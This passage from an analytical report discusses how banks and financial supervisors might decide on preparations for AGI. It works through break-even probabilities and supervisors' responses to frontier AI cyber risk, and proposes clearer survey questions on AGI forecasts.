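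Neither side in this dispute was discussing AGI, only AI that firms are using or could soon use, but the dispute does show how the two attitudes differ. An authority can give a distant danger a low priority and still watch for signs that it is getting closer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes the Financial Policy Committee's plans to do something like this for AI in general, combining surveys, market intelligence and information from supervisors in monitoring that can adapt as the technology changes. An organisation that does this can sensibly leave AGI off its list of leading risks, but the omission is harder to defend if the organisation never looks at the subject again.

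The Cambridge list of leading risks does not show which organisations have contingency plans for AGI. But the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also reports how firms treat algorithmic bias, a risk that already exists. Bias was a leading risk for 42% of firms, yet about two-thirds do not monitor their AI for bias or discrimination. Firms that do not monitor a familiar problem are unlikely to have prepared for AGI. This casts some doubt, at least for these firms, on the view that they rank AGI low because they have already planned for it.

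Priorities may change quickly, as the paper predicts. In the Bank of England's Systemic Risk Survey, no firm mentioned AI in the first half of 2023. The share rose to 16% in the first half of 2025, 20% in the second half and 32% in early 2026. With only 57 firms in the survey, chance could explain part of the latest jump, but not the rise over three years. Firms may start to worry about AGI just as suddenly, once they can see its effects. Some preparations take longer, though. A bank that needs three years to retrain its staff would have to begin in 2027 to be ready by 2030, even if AGI was still near the bottom of its list.

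## Using the figures and asking the question better

A bank's board needs a way to choose preparations for AGI while the forecasts still disagree.

### Which preparations are worth paying for

A preparation is worth making when

*p* × *A* > *C*

where *p* is again the probability of the event, *A* is the avoidable loss (*L* × *a* in the earlier formula) and *C* is the cost of preparing. Dividing *C* by *A* gives the break-even probability, above which the preparation pays for itself.

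The table applies this rule to a hypothetical bank preparing for AGI by the end of 2030, using probabilities of 5%, 20% and 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implies a figure close to 5%, and the middle firm in the Cambridge survey seems to believe the probability is near 50%. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last three columns show *p* × *A*.

| Preparation | Cost | Avoidable loss | Break-even | At 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
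|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every AI system and its supplier | 0.2 | 10 | 2% | 0.5 (yes) | 2 (yes) | 5 (yes) |
| Rehearse running payments without AI | 1 | 25 | 4% | 1.25 (yes) | 5 (yes) | 12.5 (yes) |
| Retrain staff whose work AGI could do | 3 | 20 | 15% | 1 (no) | 4 (yes) | 10 (yes) |
| Leave businesses that AGI could undercut | 12 | 30 | 40% | 1.5 (no) | 6 (no) | 15 (yes) |
| Hold extra capital | 8 | 10 | 80% | 0.5 (no) | 2 (no) | 5 (no) |

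Whichever of the three forecasts the bank believes, it should list its AI systems, rehearse a payments failure and hold no extra capital for AGI. The board needs to debate the date of AGI only when it considers retraining staff or leaving vulnerable businesses.

The avoidable losses are guesses, and someone who wants a project approved can always imagine a bigger loss. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to the common argument that preparing too little costs more than preparing too much. That argument can justify almost any spending if taken far enough. One check is to halve every loss estimate, which doubles all the break-even probabilities. At a probability of 5%, only the list of AI systems is then still worth its cost.

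Many preparations also have benefits that do not depend on AGI. If those benefits are worth *B*, the break-even probability falls to (*C* − *B*) / *A*. For instance, retrained staff would make better use of the AI the bank already has. If that were worth $2.5 million, the break-even probability for retraining would fall from 15% to 2.5%, and the bank should retrain its staff at all three probabilities. Sarma and colleagues would prioritize investments like this, which are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

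The rule leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which a board often has. Suppose the board puts the chance of AGI at 20% today and expects that in a year its estimate will either rise to 50% (one chance in three) or fall to 5% (two chances in three). Leaving the vulnerable businesses today would cost $12 million and avoid an expected loss of only $6 million. If the board waits, it will leave only if its estimate rises to 50%, in which case leaving would bring a net gain of $3 million. Waiting is therefore worth $1 million on average, and the board could sensibly spend up to that amount now on plans for a quick exit. But if a year's delay cut the avoidable loss from $30 million to $24 million, the gain from waiting would disappear.

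Waiting makes sense only if somebody keeps checking the evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on developments that would make an organisation reconsider its plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. They advise against automatic responses, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little. They also argue that security measures should be based on what AI has been shown to do, while help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are observed, as long as governments have set up the programmes beforehand.

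The event that would cause a bank a loss is often narrower than AGI. A rival that could give mortgage advice without any staff would hurt the bank's advice business even if no machine could do every other job. The board should then estimate the probability of such a rival, which is probably higher than that of AGI.

In the example, extra capital saves the bank only $10 million. If it also saved depositors and other banks $190 million, the break-even probability for a supervisor would be 4% instead of 80%. Supervisors can therefore think AGI is much less likely than firms do and still have good reason to demand more precautions.

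### What the survey can tell a board

The Cambridge survey does not give a value for *p*. It found that 44% of respondents expect AGI by 2030, which is compatible with an average probability estimate anywhere from 22% to 72%. The bank in the example has a break-even probability of 40%, so the result could support either staying in its vulnerable businesses or leaving them. The easiest mistake is to read the result as a 44% chance of AGI by 2030, which would lead the bank to leave because 44% is just above break-even.

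Even the exact average would only describe what respondents think. Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific dates among the least robust signals of progress towards AGI. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

The survey is more useful as evidence of what people in finance believe, because they act on their beliefs whether or not those beliefs are right. A bank that expects AGI by 2030 may hire fewer trainees, and if AGI does not arrive, it will be short of experienced staff in the 2030s. A supervisor that knows half the firms in a sample like this one expect AGI can ask the firms it oversees whether they are making such plans.

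Shared optimism can also threaten financial stability. In August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, warned that investors' borrowing to buy shares and bonds, combined with high prices and optimism about AI, could make a fall in the markets worse.

Plans are likely to clash where the groups differ. More firms than supervisors have agentic AI or expect to have it by 2030, so some firms may ask for approval of systems that their supervisor has not prepared to examine. Firms and supervisors also disagree about who is responsible for AI's mistakes, so a bank that plans to give AI more independence should discuss responsibility with its supervisor before signing a long vendor contract.

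### What supervisors know about AI in their markets

To apply the rule, a supervisor needs to know how much its firms depend on AI. Most authorities do not collect that information, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

| Data on | Collect now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
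| Model risk and data quality | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 9% | 42% | 50% |
| AI-driven market correlations | 5% | 37% | 57% |
| Discrimination and bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |

Even if every authority carries out its plans, only 57% of them will be collecting data on adoption by early 2028. The gap is widest for some risks that could spread through the whole system, such as market correlations, where AI at many firms buys or sells the same things at once.

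These figures count authorities rather than countries, and a small securities regulator may rely on data from its country's central bank. The authorities also answered before the events of spring 2026, so some may have changed their plans. Others may want the data but lack the means to collect it. According to The Standard, Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said at the launch of the Cambridge report that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to use AI themselves. In the survey, 79% of supervisors wanted investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments.

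Data on adoption would greatly improve estimates of the avoidable loss, though not predictions of when AGI will arrive. The loss matters just as much to the decision as the timing. A supervisor who knows that 40 banks run their payments on the same model can work out what would happen if it failed. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026), an International Monetary Fund article, makes better knowledge of AI use and dependencies one of three priorities for central banks.

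### How supervisors responded to Mythos

Supervisors have moved faster when they could see what a model could do. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, which cybersecurity experts considered a serious challenge to banks and their older computer systems. That same month, Canada's banking regulator emailed banks' technology chiefs a warning about the model. The email was later released under access-to-information rules and reported in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026).

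Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that in May the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks to fix weaknesses in their technology faster, while American regulators had set no formal expectations. On 7 July the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises, asking them to assess their vulnerability to AI-enabled attacks and submit plans by 31 October, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. Banks also had to rank their most important computer systems.

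Authorities approached the AI developers too. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), a paper from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic agreed to brief the FSB on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the global financial system. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. He asked authorities to support the safe release of models. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, he also wanted financial institutions to prepare for several firms failing at once, or for the failure of a technology they share.

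*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October six people familiar with the matter were describing a wider effort by banking regulators to contain the risks of AI. In the United States, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, under which controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology. A basic program that can move money may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank can follow this principle without deciding whether any of its systems counts as AGI.

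Most of these measures address attacks that AI already makes easier, so they are worth taking even if AGI never arrives, as is the payments rehearsal in the example. Their timing also fits Sarma and colleagues' advice on security measures, because the Canadian warning came within weeks of the model's release.

### AGI in central banks' scenarios

Central banks have done much less about AGI itself. The Bank of England is running scenario analyses and simulations of AI risks, but Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes a focus on "herding", where trading agents all behave alike. The Funcas paper bases its four scenarios on past events, including the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 and the CrowdStrike computer outage of 2024. Past events give such exercises realistic numbers, but none involved a machine that could do most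 people's jobs.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system, has at least heard a presentation on AGI. At a Board workshop, the economist Anton Korinek presented *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI* (2025), a set of slides that described AGI as the next step after AI agents and covered scenario planning and the economic "paradigm shift" that AGI could bring. Korinek was an invited academic, so his talk does not show what the Board believes or plans.

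Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, came close to the subject in February by setting out three scenarios in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* According to Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026), Barr thought research best supported the gradual scenario, in which many workers retrain and the economy avoids mass unemployment. *AI doomsday where many workers are essentially unemployable is totally possible* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a more extreme scenario, in which a "jobless boom" leaves a significant part of the population "essentially unemployable". That is one possible effect of AGI, and a central bank could study it without agreeing on a definition of AGI or a date for its arrival.

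Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reported that central bankers at the ECB's annual conference in Portugal broadly agreed that AI could cause problems they cannot yet imagine. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told the conference that AI is likely to be the next "general purpose technology". Economists use that term for inventions that change the whole economy, such as electricity, and it does not mean AGI despite the similar name.

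No central bank seems to have published a stress test that assumes AGI. A bank could make a first attempt without estimating how likely AGI is. It could assume that AI is doing half of all office work within two years and ask which loans would go unpaid and which firms would lose their main source of income.

### A better set of questions

A new survey could ask about forecasts and risks much more clearly. It would open with a definition: "Human-level AI means a system that, without help, can do at least 90% of the tasks in every job that people do mainly at a computer, and can do them as well as an experienced professional."

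1. What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that human-level AI will exist anywhere in the world by the end of 2027, 2030, 2035 and 2045?
2. What is the chance that at least one in ten financial firms in your country will be using it in their daily work by each of those dates?
3. How much harm could each of these risks do to your organisation, or to the firms you supervise, in the next year and in the next five years? (1 to 7)
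4. What is your job, and are you giving your own view or your organisation's official position?
5. On how many of your last five working days did you use AI for work?
6. What share of your organisation's revenue comes from selling AI, and do you own shares or options in an AI company?
7. May we ask you the same questions again in six months?

Each change removes an ambiguity in the Cambridge results, but makes the questionnaire longer or gives people a reason not to answer.

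| Change | Ambiguity it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based definition | What respondents mean by AGI | More to read, and no direct comparison with the 2026 figures |
| Existence and deployment separate | Whether "achieved" means built or in use | Eight forecasts instead of four |
| Probability for each of four years | How sure respondents are, and what those who reject 2030 expect | Slower than ticking a box, and some people write 50% when they have no idea |
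| Risks at one and five years | Whether AGI ranks low because it seems distant | Twice as many ratings |
| Respondent's role | Whether the groups differ because different kinds of staff replied | Seconds to answer, but could identify someone at a small authority |
| AI use | Whether experience goes with earlier dates | Seconds to answer |
| Financial stake | Whether people with more to gain give earlier dates | Some people will refuse or give up |
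| Same people again | Whether opinions changed or different people replied | The survey must keep contact details, and some people drop out each time |

The definition avoids the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" because labels change. A US executive order published in October 2026 adopted "Super Intelligence" as the term for technologies that the law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC's framework therefore uses it for ordinary AI in customer service and fraud detection. An American bank with a chatbot could now truthfully answer yes if asked whether superintelligence already exists. To allow comparison with the 2026 results, the Centre could also ask a randomly chosen half of the sample the old question, after the new ones.

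An online form could catch some careless answers by checking for contradictions. The probability that human-level AI exists cannot fall from one date to a later one, and the probability that firms use it cannot be higher than the probability that it exists. The form should also offer "don't know".

The risk ratings would take the most time. The Cambridge charts show 21 risks, so rating each one for two periods would require 42 answers. Instead, each respondent could rate human-level AI and seven of the other 20 risks, chosen at random, which would take only 16 answers. About 119 of 340 firms would still rate each of the other risks, enough for an average but not for a detailed breakdown by region.

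Questions about money should come near the end, with an option not to answer, so that anyone who objects to them has already given a forecast. Asking about organisations' revenue is less intrusive than asking about personal shareholdings. If the question about shareholdings puts too many people off in a trial, the Centre should drop it.

Surveying the same people each round, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel, is the most expensive change. If 70% of the remaining participants reply in each round, only about 40 of 118 supervisors would remain after three further rounds. But a small panel can still measure change well, because most of the differences between people stay the same from one round to the next. If the correlation between people's answers in two rounds is *r*, a panel needs only 1 − *r* times as many people as each of two separate samples to measure an average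 change equally well. With a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 40 is as precise as two separate samples of 200 people each. The people who drop out may differ from those who stay, so the Centre should also recruit some new respondents in each round.

All the questions together might take six minutes, which is a lot to add to a questionnaire mainly about something else. If there is only room for a minute of questions, the Centre should keep the definition, ask for the probability that human-level AI will exist by 2030 and by 2035, and record the respondent's job. It could first send this short version to the organisations that answered in 2025–26, if it still has their contact details.
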